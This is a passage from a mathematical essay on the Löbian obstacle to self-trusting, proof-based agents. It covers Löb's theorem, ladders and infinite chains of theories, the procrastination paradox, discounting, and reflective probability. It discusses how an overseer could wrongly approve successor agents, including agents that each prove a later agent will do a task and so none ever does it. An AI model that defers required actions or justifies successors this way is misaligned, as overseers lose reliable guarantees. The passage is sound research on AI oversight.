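where U is expected utility, a measure of how good the results will be on average. The agent checks the proof. If it is valid, the agent does a, and otherwise it does f(o).

In the server example, the observation is the program's text, the fallback is to refuse to run it, and the suggester is the stronger reasoner. Anyone who believes the theorems of T can see that this agent does at least as well as its fallback policy, however bad the suggester is.

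Now suppose the proposed action is to replace the agent with a new version of the same design, with its own suggester, fallback policy f′, utility function U′ and theory T′. The new version will respond to an observation o′ that has not arrived yet, using a proof that nobody has found yet. Write a′ for whatever it will do. The old agent needs a proof that making the replacement is at least as good as f(o), and Fallenstein and Soares build one as follows:

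1. The expected utility of making the replacement is the average of U′(o′, a′) over the possible observations. (The full version also allows for the new agent breaking down.)
2. If the new version always used its fallback, that average would be at least U(o, f(o)). This is an assumption about the environment.
3. The new version's code shows that, for every o′, either a′ is the fallback action or T′ proves that U′(o′, a′) ≥ U′(o′, f′(o′)).
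4. Therefore U′(o′, a′) ≥ U′(o′, f′(o′)) for every o′, and the target theorem follows from the first two steps.

In step 3 the inequality is provable, and in step 4 it is true. Moving from one to the other requires the soundness schema, so the old agent must be able to prove □φ → φ in T, where □ means "provable in T′" and φ is any inequality of this form. The old agent can see from the code that the new version checks every proof before acting, but it still has to infer "the claim will be true" from "there will be a valid proof".

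The designers used the same argument when they decided to build the first agent, because they believed that T was sound. Fallenstein and Soares want the agent to be able to justify its successor with that argument too. The natural choice would be for the successor to use the same theory, so that T′ = T.

### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem rules this out. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if a theory T proves □φ → φ, then T already proves φ. The proof resembles Curry's paradox, which seems to prove any claim, such as that Santa Claus is real. Let S be the sentence "If S is true, Santa Claus is real." Suppose S is true. Then what it says holds, so Santa Claus is real. We have now shown that if S is true, Santa Claus is real. That is what S says, so S is true, and therefore Santa Claus is real.

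A consistent theory like PA escapes this paradox because it cannot define truth for its own sentences. It can define provability, however, and the assumption □φ → φ makes provability enough like truth for the trick to work. *The Unprovability of Consistency* derives the theorem from three properties of □, known as the derivability conditions:

- **P1.** If T proves A, then T proves □A. Given an actual proof of A, T can check it.
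- **P2.** T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Joining a proof of A → B to a proof of A gives a proof of B.
- **P3.** T proves □A → □□A. This is P1 carried out inside T, and for PA, showing that it holds takes about a dozen pages.

The proof also uses the diagonal lemma, the tool with which Gödel built sentences that refer to themselves. It supplies a sentence S that T proves equivalent to "if S is provable, then φ". Assume that T proves □φ → φ. Then T proves each of the following:

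1. S ↔ (□S → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. □S → □(□S → φ), from line 1 by P1 and P2.
3. □S → (□□S → □φ), from line 2 by P2.
4. □S → □□S, by P3.
5. □S → □φ, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □S → φ, from line 5 and the assumption.
7. S, from lines 1 and 6.
8. □S, from line 7 by P1.
9. φ, from lines 6 and 8.

Only line 6 uses the assumption. Before that line, T has shown that if S is provable, then φ is provable. The assumption lets T infer φ from "φ is provable", so T can now prove "if S is provable, then φ", which is equivalent to S.

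Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. If φ is "0 = 1", then □φ → φ means that if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is false, this is equivalent to T being consistent. By Löb's theorem, if T proves its own consistency, it also proves 0 = 1.

One can write down a theory that extends ZFC and includes the schema for itself among its axioms, but that theory is inconsistent and so proves every statement. If the agent adopted it, the suggester could attach a valid proof to any action. In the server example, the suggester could prove "this program never deletes the file" about a program whose first instruction is to delete it, and the agent would approve the run.

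If the agent uses ZFC for both versions and does not add the schema, it stays consistent but cannot complete step 4, which is the Löbian obstacle. This model treats keeping the current code as a choice like any other, so the agent cannot use the argument to justify even that. It could approve a successor that uses a weaker theory, but a chain of such approvals creates other problems.

### Each proof and all proofs

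Löb's theorem is consistent with the ease of checking the Riemann proof, because for any particular string p, PA can prove "if p is a proof of φ, then φ". If p is a proof of φ, then PA proves φ by p itself, and the conditional follows. If p is not a proof of φ, PA can verify this by calculation, and the conditional is true because its "if" part is false.

Each instance of the schema is a claim about all strings: "if any string is a proof of φ, then φ". PA can prove this for each string separately, but a proof must be finite, and PA has no finite proof that covers every string unless it can already prove φ. A guarantee that PA's proofs of φ are correct is then useless.

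If every proof has to pass a checker before anyone acts on it, the overseer doesn't need the schema. The Riemann case suggests that such checking is often practical, since a large computer checked 17 million lines in a few minutes. The overseer needs the schema only if it must approve the prover before the proofs exist, or if it never gets to see them.

### Trusting only short proofs

Real provers have limited time and memory, so the overseer might try to trust only proofs of at most n symbols. For any fixed n and φ, a theory can prove "if φ has a proof of at most n symbols, then φ", because it can check each of the finitely many strings of at most that length, as PA did above.

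This guarantee is impractically long. An alphabet of 50 symbols gives nearly 10<sup>170</sup> strings of 100 symbols, and an overseer that could check them all could have found the reasoner's proofs itself.

A version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs would apply to a much shorter guarantee. The argument is the same, but with symbols counted. Let S now be equivalent to "if S has a proof of at most m symbols, then φ", with m somewhat smaller than n. A proof of S within m symbols can be extended to a proof of φ within n symbols, and the guarantee then gives φ, which proves S. If the guarantee is short, this whole proof of S fits within m symbols, so the condition in S holds and φ follows.

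If a theory can prove the guarantee with a proof much shorter than n, it can therefore prove φ too. How much shorter depends on how many symbols the theory needs to write out the check of a given proof. So unless the theory can prove φ anyway, its proof of the guarantee must get longer as the guarantee covers longer proofs. A stronger party could manage this when licensing a weaker prover, but here the overseer is the weaker party. The overseer also can't save effort by proving a single guarantee for every n at once, because every proof has some length and this would be the original schema again.

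The bounded theorem can also help prove that two programs will cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it finds a proof, within a length limit, that the other will cooperate. A Löb-style argument shows that if the limit is high enough, both find such a proof and cooperate. Earlier schemes required each program to check whether the other was an exact copy, so a trivial difference in the code could prevent cooperation.

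### Weakening the logic

Another possible escape from Löb's theorem is to give up one of the properties its proof uses. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) considers this for logics in which □φ means "the agent knows φ" or "the agent believes φ". P1 then means that the agent knows every theorem of the logic, and P2 that it knows what follows from its knowledge. P3, which philosophers call positive introspection, means that if the agent knows something, it knows that it knows it. The self-referential sentence S becomes "If I know this sentence, then φ", which any human can understand.

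Ahrenbach shows that the usual logics of knowledge and belief fail if they allow such sentences. S5, the most prominent logic of knowledge, has the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true. This is the soundness schema read in terms of knowledge, so by Löb's theorem the agent knows every sentence, including false ones. KD45, a standard logic of belief, allows false beliefs and requires only that the agent never believes a contradiction. But by P1 the agent believes that it meets this requirement, so by Löb's theorem it believes a contradiction.

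Ahrenbach offers two "Löb-safe" logics as replacements, but any such replacement has to give something up. Banning self-reference would leave a logic that does not fit human-like reasoners. P1 and P2 belong to every standard logic of this kind. Dropping the axiom that knowledge is true would allow an agent to know falsehoods, which Ahrenbach declines to defend. A logic that keeps all of these has to give up positive introspection. Its agent may hold that everything it knows is true, but it will sometimes know something without knowing that it does, and then it cannot apply this general trust to that thing.

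This may describe people fairly, but it does not help with a prover that uses PA or ZFC. For those theories, P3 is a mathematical fact about proofs, so nobody can choose to drop it.

### Verified programs and self-trusting people

Engineers routinely prove programs correct despite the obstacle, because most of these proofs don't need the schema. A proof that a sorting program puts lists in order follows the program's steps, and the program's behaviour doesn't depend on what any theory can prove. The schema matters for programs that act on any statement they find a proof of, or that certify proofs for others.

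Lean's developers faced such a case after the bug of July 2026. Breitner first tried to build a checker that would justify each of its own steps in a simple version of set theory. This would have confirmed each proof the checker accepted, without showing much about the checker as a whole. The checker was too slow because every check required a lot of extra bookkeeping.

Breitner then supervised Claude in writing con-leche, a proof checker described in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026). Claude proved that every collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that all of it can be read as true statements about sets. A contradiction has no model, so con-leche can never accept a proof of one. This is approval in advance, because the guarantee covers proofs that did not exist yet, including the Riemann proof a few weeks later.

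The guarantee does not conflict with Löb's theorem, because it assumes that the set theory used for the model is consistent. Without such an assumption, Lean would have proved the consistency of its own logic. So con-leche's proof rules out programming mistakes in the checking algorithm, but gives no independent reason to trust the axioms. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also contain mistakes. To guard against them, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a second language, Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm.

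People also rely on their own future judgement without proving that they are sound. This came up in the 2013 online discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a post presenting Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft paper on the obstacle. One participant argued that the problem has little bearing on humans, who cannot rewrite themselves much. Another objected that any agent that takes in information is constantly modifying itself. A further reply was that an agent's ability to reason about how it will change matters more than its ability to rewrite its code. Most artificial agents never reason this way, but a sophisticated one should be able to foresee that new evidence will change its beliefs and conclude that its decisions will improve.

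People expect themselves to be right more often, which is much weaker than the soundness schema and allows for a few mistakes. The human example therefore shows that useful self-trust is possible without proof, but not that a proof-based agent can have it.

The post argued for proof on the grounds that errors accumulate. If each self-modification passes its tests but carries an independent 1% risk of disaster, the risk over a hundred modifications is about 63%. With proofs, the main risk is that the axioms are false, and that risk does not grow with each modification. The con-leche case only partly supports this argument, because mistakes in the checker, the compiler or the formal statement add risks beyond false axioms.

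The most persistent critic in the discussion doubted that the model was relevant at all. The critic thought one could just as well model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts its own weightings, and that work on any one model was very unlikely to apply to the systems people would eventually build. The defence was that research has to start with some precise model, just as it helps to know how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power before building a chess computer with limited power. The post itself said it was very far from describing how a realistic AI would work.

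The critic's doubt still applies to AI systems in general, because an agent that does not choose its successors by proof will not meet the obstacle in this form. The model fits well where people do rely on machine-made proofs. For example, Lean's developers could approve a checker in advance only by assuming that a certain theory is consistent, which Lean's own logic cannot prove.

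## Approving a chain of successors

An overseer who approves one reasoner may in effect approve many, because that reasoner may later rewrite its own code or hand over to a newer system. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes letting programs modify themselves if every modification carries a proof, and suggests that this could allow new ways of organizing self-improving systems. The agent that acts only on proofs already works like this. Löb's theorem prevents it from approving a successor that uses the same theory as the agent, so each successor's theory has to differ from its predecessor's.

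### A ladder of theories

The simplest way to make an agent's theory differ from its successor's is to define a sequence of theories. Let T<sub>0</sub> be ZFC, and let each theory T<sub>n+1</sub> be T<sub>n</sub> plus the soundness schema for T<sub>n</sub>. An agent that uses T<sub>7</sub> can prove that whatever T<sub>6</sub> proves is true, so it can approve a successor that checks proofs in T<sub>6</sub>. That successor can approve one that uses T<sub>5</sub>. After seven rewrites, the agent uses ZFC and cannot justify an eighth in the same way.

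The ladder is not a risky assumption. Fallenstein and Soares point out that all its theories are consistent if one accepts ZFC and a single inaccessible cardinal, which is less than Lean's logic assumes. But the agent runs out of levels. Keeping the current code counts as a choice that needs approval, so an agent that reviewed itself once a day would reach the bottom level in a week.

Starting at a higher level only postpones the end of the chain. The levels can extend past the whole numbers to the infinite ordinals, the first of which is ω. An agent at level ω could approve a successor at level one trillion, but each later successor would need a lower level than the one before. Every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so the chain can be as long as one likes but never infinite. *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* makes the same point about a related design.

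### The button nobody presses

One might avoid running out of successors by looking for an endless sequence T<sub>0</sub>, T<sub>1</sub>, T<sub>2</sub> and so on in which each theory proves the soundness of the next. The subscripts now increase along the chain, so every theory has a successor.

Suppose that agents with these theories act one after another, one per time step, forever. They want someone to press a certain button at some time, and do not care when. Agent n presses it unless T<sub>n</sub> proves that a later agent will. To keep things simple, suppose also that the agents can search through all proofs. Agent 0 reasons as follows:

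1. Agent 1 will either press the button or leave it alone.
2. If agent 1 leaves it alone, then T<sub>1</sub> proves that a later agent will press it, because agent 1 follows the same rule as I do.
3. Whatever T<sub>1</sub> proves is true, so in that case a later agent will press it.
4. Either way, someone after me will press the button, so I can leave it alone.

Agent 1 reasons the same way about agent 2, and so does every later agent about its successor. Each has a valid proof in its own theory, but none ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox, after people who always plan to do a task later.

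Every theory in the sequence proves something false, namely that someone will press the button. Sound theories therefore cannot form such a sequence, at least not one that a program could list for the agents to use. Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong proved a theorem to this effect. If theories extending PA form an infinite sequence in which each proves the next sound, then all of them have only nonstandard models.

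A model of a theory is a collection of objects for which all the theory's axioms hold. The ordinary whole numbers are the standard model of PA. A nonstandard model contains 0, 1, 2 and so on, but also extra "numbers" larger than all of these, which PA's axioms do not rule out. A theory with only nonstandard models can be consistent, but at least one of its claims about the ordinary numbers must be false. In the models of the agents' theories, someone presses the button at a time step after every ordinary time step.

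*Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) presents a sequence of such theories constructed by the logician Albert Visser. A program can list the theories, all of them are consistent, and each proves every instance of the soundness schema for the next. An overseer who tested these agents only for contradictions would never find a fault.

The Löbian obstacle prevents this mistake. If an agent and its successor both use ZFC, the agent cannot take the third step of the argument. It therefore cannot prove that a later agent will press the button, so it presses the button itself. On the seven-step ladder, the agents can put the task off only until one of them uses ZFC. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

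### Probabilities instead of proofs

Replacing proofs with probabilities does not by itself solve the problem. Paul Christiano and colleagues devised a scheme in which a reasoner assigns near-exact probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, and Fallenstein and Soares report that the scheme is subject to the paradox in almost the same form.

Reflective oracles have the same flaw. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that toss coins and consult the oracle themselves. Asked whether a program outputs 1 with probability above p, the oracle answers yes if the probability is higher than p and no if it is lower. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random. This lets it answer consistently even when a program asks whether its own chance of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs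 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, so the program outputs 1 exactly half the time.

Let a<sub>i</sub> be the probability that agent i presses the button. Let b<sub>i</sub> be the probability, according to the oracle, that agent i or a later agent presses it. Two rules connect them:

- b<sub>i</sub> is at least as large as a<sub>i</sub> and at least as large as b<sub>i+1</sub>. If agent i certainly does not press, b<sub>i</sub> equals b<sub>i+1</sub>.
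- Agent i must press if b<sub>i+1</sub> is below 1. If b<sub>i+1</sub> is exactly 1, the oracle may give either answer, so the agent may press or not.

Suppose that b<sub>i</sub> is below 1 for some agent i. Then b<sub>i+1</sub> is below 1 too, so agent i must press. But then a<sub>i</sub> is 1, so b<sub>i</sub> is 1, which contradicts the assumption. So b<sub>i</sub> is 1 for every agent. Every agent is therefore free not to press, and the rules still hold if none of them press. In that case, the oracle assigns probability 1 to a press that never happens. Procrastination is optional for these agents, whereas agents in the logical version must procrastinate.

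The values b<sub>i</sub> depend only on one another, so they can be consistent even if no agent ever presses. Agents with some doubt about their successors would behave better. If an agent thinks that leaving the task to others has a 1% chance of failing, it values waiting at 0.99 and pressing at 1, so it presses. The paradox therefore depends on complete trust in the successor or on indifference to small risks.

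### An endless chain of sound theories

An endless chain of sound theories becomes possible if each agent trusts the next on fewer claims. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes one that came out of work with Christiano at a workshop in December 2013. Its theories are:

T<sub>n</sub> = PA + "if n does not encode a ZFC proof of a contradiction, then T<sub>n+1</sub> is consistent".

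The definition of each theory T<sub>n</sub> refers to the next theory, T<sub>n+1</sub>, which the diagonal lemma allows. If ZFC is consistent, PA can prove for any particular n, by decoding it, that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. T<sub>n</sub> therefore proves that T<sub>n+1</sub> is consistent.

It may seem that such a sequence must hide a contradiction somewhere. Fallenstein shows that it does not, by asking what ZFC can prove about it:

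1. Suppose that ZFC is inconsistent, and let n be the first number that encodes a proof of a contradiction. The extra axiom of T<sub>n</sub> then has a false condition and adds nothing, so T<sub>n</sub> is equivalent to PA. The theory before it is equivalent to PA plus "PA is consistent", and so on back to T<sub>0</sub>. ZFC proves that all these theories are consistent.
2. ZFC therefore proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, T<sub>0</sub> is consistent". This is equivalent to "if T<sub>0</sub> is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent".
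3. If T<sub>0</sub> really were inconsistent, ZFC could check the contradiction and would then prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, ZFC would be inconsistent.

If ZFC is consistent, then T<sub>0</sub> and all the later theories are too. If T<sub>n+1</sub> contained a contradiction, T<sub>n</sub> could prove that it did. But T<sub>n</sub> also proves that T<sub>n+1</sub> is consistent, so T<sub>n</sub> would be inconsistent as well. Since all the theories are consistent, their extra axioms are true, and the theories are therefore sound.

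An agent that uses T<sub>n</sub> can trust its successor's proof that nothing forbidden ever happens, as long as a program can check the record up to any given time. As with a proof that a program never deletes a file, trusting this proof requires only that the successor's theory, T<sub>n+1</sub>, is consistent, which T<sub>n</sub> proves. Fallenstein's example of a suitable goal is "do not destroy the world", assuming the world is computable.

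Consistency is not enough to justify trusting the claim that someone will eventually press the button. Even if the claim is false, no record up to any given time can refute it, because someone might still press the button later.

Each theory in this chain is also weaker than the one before it, but the chain does not run out as the ladder does. Logicians measure a theory's strength by an ordinal, and ordinals cannot decrease forever, so from some point on all the theories have the same strength by this measure.

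No agent in the chain can prove, as a single statement, that every link holds. Łełyk and Walsh credit Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay with discovering that a program can list a sequence of theories in which each proves the next one consistent, although PA cannot prove that this holds for the whole sequence. The agents don't need the general statement, because if agent n knows that agent n+1 will act only on a proof that nothing forbidden will ever happen, that covers the whole future. An overseer approving the design as a whole does need an assumption from outside the chain, such as the consistency of ZFC.

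The chain has practical problems too. According to *Vingean Reflection*, a workshop summary, agents on such chains trust their successors but not exact copies of themselves, so they want to rewrite their code every time they examine it. They also cannot rely on their own notes. If an agent's notebook lists a theorem it proved a week ago, the agent can conclude that its theory proves the theorem, but it needs the soundness schema to conclude that the theorem is true.

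### Where endless trust stops

Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, located the limit more exactly. They built an endless chain in which each theory proves that the next is right about claims such as "every request eventually gets a reply", including simple claims that something will eventually happen. The theories have a false axiom, but it does not lead to any false conclusion of this kind.

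For claims one step more complex, such as "from some time on, the server never crashes", they proved that no program can list an endless chain of theories in which each theory is reliable, meaning right about such claims, and proves that the next one is reliable. Suppose there were such a chain. Removing its first theory leaves another chain of the same kind. The first theory proves that the second is reliable, and it is itself reliable enough to be consistent with the fact that every later theory proves the next one reliable. It is therefore consistent to suppose that such a chain exists. Anyone who assumed such a chain could thus prove the assumption consistent, which by Gödel's theorem is possible only if the assumption is inconsistent. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) sums up results of this type as showing that endless descending chains are either complicated to describe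 or contain unsound theories.

The button in the original story is outside this limit. The agents there search through all of the infinitely many proofs, and an agent presses the button only if none of them shows that a later agent will. "Someone will press the button" therefore means "there is an agent for which no such proof exists", which has the same form as the claim about the server.

If each agent has a time limit instead, a program can check whether it presses the button, and the claim becomes simple enough for Pakhomov and Walsh's chain. An agent on that chain waits only if it has found a proof that a later agent will press the button. Such proofs are correct, so some agent does press it. That agent presses because the proofs that justify waiting get longer along the chain, and it runs out of time before finding one. But the guarantee has no deadline, so an overseer waiting for the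 press could never tell whether it had failed.

### Deadlines and discounting

An overseer should therefore word a requirement so that any breach shows up at some definite time. "The program never deletes the file" meets this condition. "The backup eventually finishes" does not, but "the backup finishes by 6 a.m." does. Prohibitions alone are not enough, because an agent can satisfy most of them by doing nothing.

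If there is a deadline, the agent that acts at the last permitted step cannot leave the button to anyone else, so it presses it, and the earlier agents are right to rely on it. But all of them may still wait for that last agent, in which case a single fault at the final step would cause a failure. The overseer can allow for this by setting the deadline earlier than necessary.

Discounting works without a fixed deadline. Fallenstein and Soares give each time step t a weight γ<sub>t</sub>, with a finite total, and a score U between 0 and 1. A proposed action a must then have at least as high a weighted total as the fallback action f. This looks like a claim about an infinite future, but it is equivalent to the following inequality holding for all whole numbers T and T′:

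Σ<sub>t≤T</sub> γ<sub>t</sub>U(a, t) + Σ<sub>t>T</sub> γ<sub>t</sub> ≥ Σ<sub>t≤T′</sub> γ<sub>t</sub>U(f, t).

The left side assigns the proposal the maximum score for everything after T, while the right side assigns the fallback zero for everything after T′. If the proposal is worse, this will be apparent at some finite T and T′, even though the scoring favors the proposal. The claim therefore has the form that agents on the endless chain of sound theories can trust.

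For example, let the weights be 1/2 for the first day, 1/4 for the second, 1/8 for the third and so on, and let a day score 1 if someone has pressed the button by then. Pressing on the first day gives a total of 1. If nobody has pressed by the end of the second day, waiting can give a total of at most 1/4, while pressing on the first day would already have scored 3/4, so two days are enough to refute the claim that waiting is as good.

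The drawback of discounting is that the distant future hardly counts. With these weights, the first ten days carry 99.9% of the total, so a disaster on the eleventh day would barely lower it. Slower discounting only delays that point. Someone who discounts the future of civilization has to accept that, for some length of time, surviving that long and then dying out is almost as good as surviving forever. An overseer can reduce the problem by discounting only the benefits and making the prohibitions permanent.

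### The finite-world objection

Sceptics reply that agents would never leave the button to their successors forever, because no real chain of agents is infinite. If the agents know that one of them will be the last, that one presses the button. The sceptics see the agents' argument as a recursion without a base case. They also think it is unreasonable to demand correct answers about infinite situations, where many systems of reasoning fail.

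One answer is that people see immediately, even in the infinite case, that waiting will not complete the task. A formal model that cannot reproduce this judgement is missing something about good reasoning, which makes it harder to trust in other cases. This argument persuades only people who already expect the infinite case to be informative about finite ones.

A better answer is that the first agent's mistake does not depend on how long the world lasts. If the agents reason as though time had no end, and someone switches the machine off after a million steps, they will never have pressed the button. A finite world helps only if the agents take its end into account, as they do when they have a deadline.

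Even a very small group of agents can leave verification to one another, so that none of them does it. *Vingean Reflection* considers an agent that faces a hard decision and sees an exact copy of itself, in the same situation, take some action. Since the copy takes only actions that it can prove safe, it seems that the agent could save time by imitating it. One commenter objected that anyone could then make the agent take any action by credibly predicting that it would. The agent would conclude that the action must be safe, since it takes only safe actions, and would then take it, although nobody had checked. The commenter wanted a guarantee that, for every decision, some particular version of the agent had done the verification. In response, the problem was restricted to copies that had made the decision on their own.

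## Letting a reasoner assign probabilities to its own probabilities

To trust a successor in general, an agent must be able to state that everything the successor concludes is true. This requires a formula True(x) that holds for the code number of a sentence exactly when the sentence is true. The agent's theory would have to prove True('φ') ↔ φ for every sentence φ, where 'φ' is the code number of φ.

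Alfred Tarski's theorem of 1936 shows that no consistent theory containing basic arithmetic can have a formula True for which it proves every sentence φ equivalent to True('φ'). The diagonal lemma, which supplied the self-referential sentence in Löb's proof, also supplies a liar sentence G that the theory proves equivalent to ¬True('G'). If the theory also proved G equivalent to True('G'), then it would prove True('G') equivalent to its own negation, which is a contradiction.

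Logicians usually respond by defining truth for one language in a second, richer language, or by accepting that some sentences are neither true nor false. Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found the second response unsatisfying. In MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, they object that a language with undefined sentences cannot test whether a sentence is undefined, and that many useful statements about oneself become undefined along with the paradoxes. In 2013 they proposed replacing "φ is true" with "φ has a probability between a and b".

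### Knowing one's probabilities to within any margin

Write P(φ) for the probability that a reasoner actually gives φ, and Pr for the symbol that refers to P in the reasoner's own language. The scheme requires that, for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Pr(φ) < b) = 1.

The sentence φ may itself contain Pr. If the reasoner assigns probability 0.99 to "the program never deletes the file", it must be certain that this probability lies between 0.98 and 1, and between 0.9899 and 0.9901, but it need not be certain that the probability is exactly 0.99.

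A converse follows, but only for closed intervals, which include their endpoints:

if P(a ≤ Pr(φ) ≤ b) > 0, then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b.

Suppose P(φ) were above b. The reasoner would then be certain, by the scheme, that Pr(φ) is above b, so it would assign probability 0 to Pr(φ) being between a and b. The same argument applies if P(φ) is below a. So if the reasoner assigns a probability above 0 to a claim of this form about itself, the claim is correct.

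Yudkowsky (2013), in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, tests the scheme on a relative of the liar sentence: "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." Call it W. A reasoner that knows its own probabilities exactly has no consistent probability to give W, but under the scheme there is one:

| Probability given to W | With exact self-knowledge | Under the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | The reasoner is certain of W, so the probability should be 1 | The same contradiction |
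| Above 0.3 | The reasoner is certain that W is false, so the probability should be 0 | The same contradiction |
| Exactly 0.3 | The reasoner is certain that W is false, so the probability should be 0 | The reasoner is certain only that the probability is as close to 0.3 as anyone cares to ask, so there is no contradiction |

In the last case, the reasoner gives a 30% chance that its probability for W is a tiny bit below 0.3, and a 70% chance that it is 0.3 or a tiny bit above. An onlooker who knows the probability is exactly 0.3 can see that W is false, but the reasoner cannot. This is also why the converse fails for open intervals. The reasoner gives a 30% chance to 0.2 < Pr(W) < 0.3, although P(W) is not in that interval. Using closed intervals in the scheme itself would restore the contradiction. A probability of exactly 0.3 lies in the closed interval from 0.3 to 0.4, so the reasoner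 would be certain that it is not below 0.3 and would have to give W probability 0.

### Why such a function exists

The proof is easiest to picture for W alone. Suppose one reasoner gives W the probability x, and a second reasoner knows the first one's probabilities to within any margin, however small. If the second reasoner interprets W as a statement about the first, it must give W a probability of 1 when x is below 0.3 and 0 when x is above 0.3. When x is exactly 0.3, it may give any probability from 0 to 1. Plotting the second reasoner's probability against x gives a line at height 1, a vertical drop at 0.3 and a line at height 0. The diagonal, where both reasoners give the same probability, crosses the drop at 0.3.

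Christiano and his co-authors do this for all sentences at once:

1. They start with any consistent theory T and add the symbol Pr to its language. Each point in their space is a complete list of probabilities, one for every sentence, that obeys the laws of probability and gives 1 to every theorem of T. The space is convex, meaning that the average of two such lists is another one. It is also compact, meaning that any infinite sequence of lists has a subsequence whose probabilities converge for every sentence.
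2. They map each list P to the set of all lists Q that describe P correctly. Q does so if it gives probability 1 to a < Pr(φ) < b whenever P(φ) is between a and b.
3. This set is never empty. One can take a model of T, let Pr stand for P in it, and let Q give 1 to every sentence that is true there and 0 to the rest. The set is also convex, because averaging two lists that are certain of a statement gives a list that is certain of it.
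4. The map has no gaps. Suppose the lists P<sub>1</sub>, P<sub>2</sub> and so on approach P, each Q<sub>n</sub> describes P<sub>n</sub> correctly, and the lists Q<sub>n</sub> approach Q. If P(φ) is strictly between a and b, then so is P<sub>n</sub>(φ) from some point on, so Q is certain of the right interval too. This step needs open intervals.
5. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, in its version for infinitely many dimensions, states that under these conditions some list belongs to the set it maps to. That list describes itself correctly, which is what the scheme requires.

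The proof doesn't show how to find the list, and no program could compute it. Such a program would give every theorem of PA a probability above 1/2 and every sentence that PA refutes a probability below 1/2. It could therefore separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no program can do.

*A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* presents a function that satisfies the scheme and is computable with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reveals whether any given program will ever stop. The construction, by Sam Eisenstat and the post's author, prevents T from predicting the function. The function searches for a proof in T that it will not behave in some particular way, and if it finds one, it behaves in that way. If T is consistent, no such proof exists, so T cannot rule out any finite pattern of behaviour. This unpredictability makes the function less useful to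 an agent that wants to reason about its own judgement. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors, which ordinary programs can run, satisfy a version of the scheme with a margin that shrinks over time.

### Infinitely small errors

The reasoner's errors about itself are smaller than any positive fraction, but they are not harmless. One reader of Yudkowsky's post considered a sentence Z that is equivalent to "Pr(Z) = 0". If P(Z) were above 1/n for some n, the reasoner would be certain that Pr(Z) is above 1/n. It would then be certain that Z is false, so P(Z) would be 0, which is a contradiction. So P(Z) is 0, and the reasoner is certain that Z is false and therefore that Pr(Z) is above 0. By the scheme, it is also certain that Pr(Z) is below 1/n for every n.

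The reasoner is certain that Pr(Z) is greater than 1/n for some n, but also certain, for each particular n, that it is not. A positive number smaller than all these fractions exists only in nonstandard models. Agents that believe someone will press the button, though no particular agent will, make the same kind of mistake, and the scheme does not prevent it.

Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, objects that the function badly fails the Gaifman condition. This condition requires the probability that some number has a property to be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that one of the numbers up to n has it. But a function that met the condition and got simple calculations right would give 1 to every truth of arithmetic and 0 to every falsehood. A formula of arithmetic that defined the function would therefore define arithmetical truth, and Tarski's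 theorem shows that no such formula exists. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) proves a limit of this kind for languages that combine arithmetic with statements about the world. The function computed with a halting oracle is definable in arithmetic, so it must fail the condition.

The reasoner also cannot believe that the scheme holds for it in general. Let H be equivalent to "Pr(H) < 1":

1. If P(H) were below 1, the reasoner would be certain that Pr(H) < 1, and therefore certain of H. So P(H) is 1.
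2. Being certain of H, the reasoner is certain that Pr(H) < 1.
3. If the scheme held for Pr, then Pr(H) < 1 would imply that the statement "Pr(H) < 1" has probability 1. This statement is equivalent to H, so Pr(H) would be 1.
4. The reasoner is certain that Pr(H) is not 1, so it must give the general claim that the scheme holds a probability of 0.

The last two steps assume that the reasoner knows it gives equivalent sentences equal probabilities. Such a reasoner is certain of every true statement of the form a < Pr(φ) < b, but it rejects one instance of the scheme: "if Pr(H) < 1, then the statement 'Pr(H) < 1' has probability 1". That instance is true because P(H) is 1, so its condition is not met. A weaker scheme avoids the problem by requiring only that the reasoner's estimates of its own estimates be right on average. Some functions satisfy this weaker scheme and also give probability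 1 to the claim that they do.

A reasoner may also be unable to prove simpler claims about its own probabilities. In *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022) study theories that prove "φ has probability 1" whenever they prove φ. They show that such a theory, if consistent, cannot prove the general statement that everything it proves has probability 1. The theory proves that 0 = 1 has probability 0, so if it could also prove the general statement, it could conclude that 0 = 1 is not provable. It would then have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

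### Where Löb's argument stops

In 2013, Stuart Armstrong asked whether Löb's theorem still holds when "provable" becomes "highly probable". Here □<sub>a</sub>φ means Pr(φ) ≥ 1 − a, so □<sub>0.1</sub>φ means that φ has a probability of at least 90%. The analogue of the theorem would be that, for every a below 1, a system that proves □<sub>a</sub>φ → φ also proves φ.

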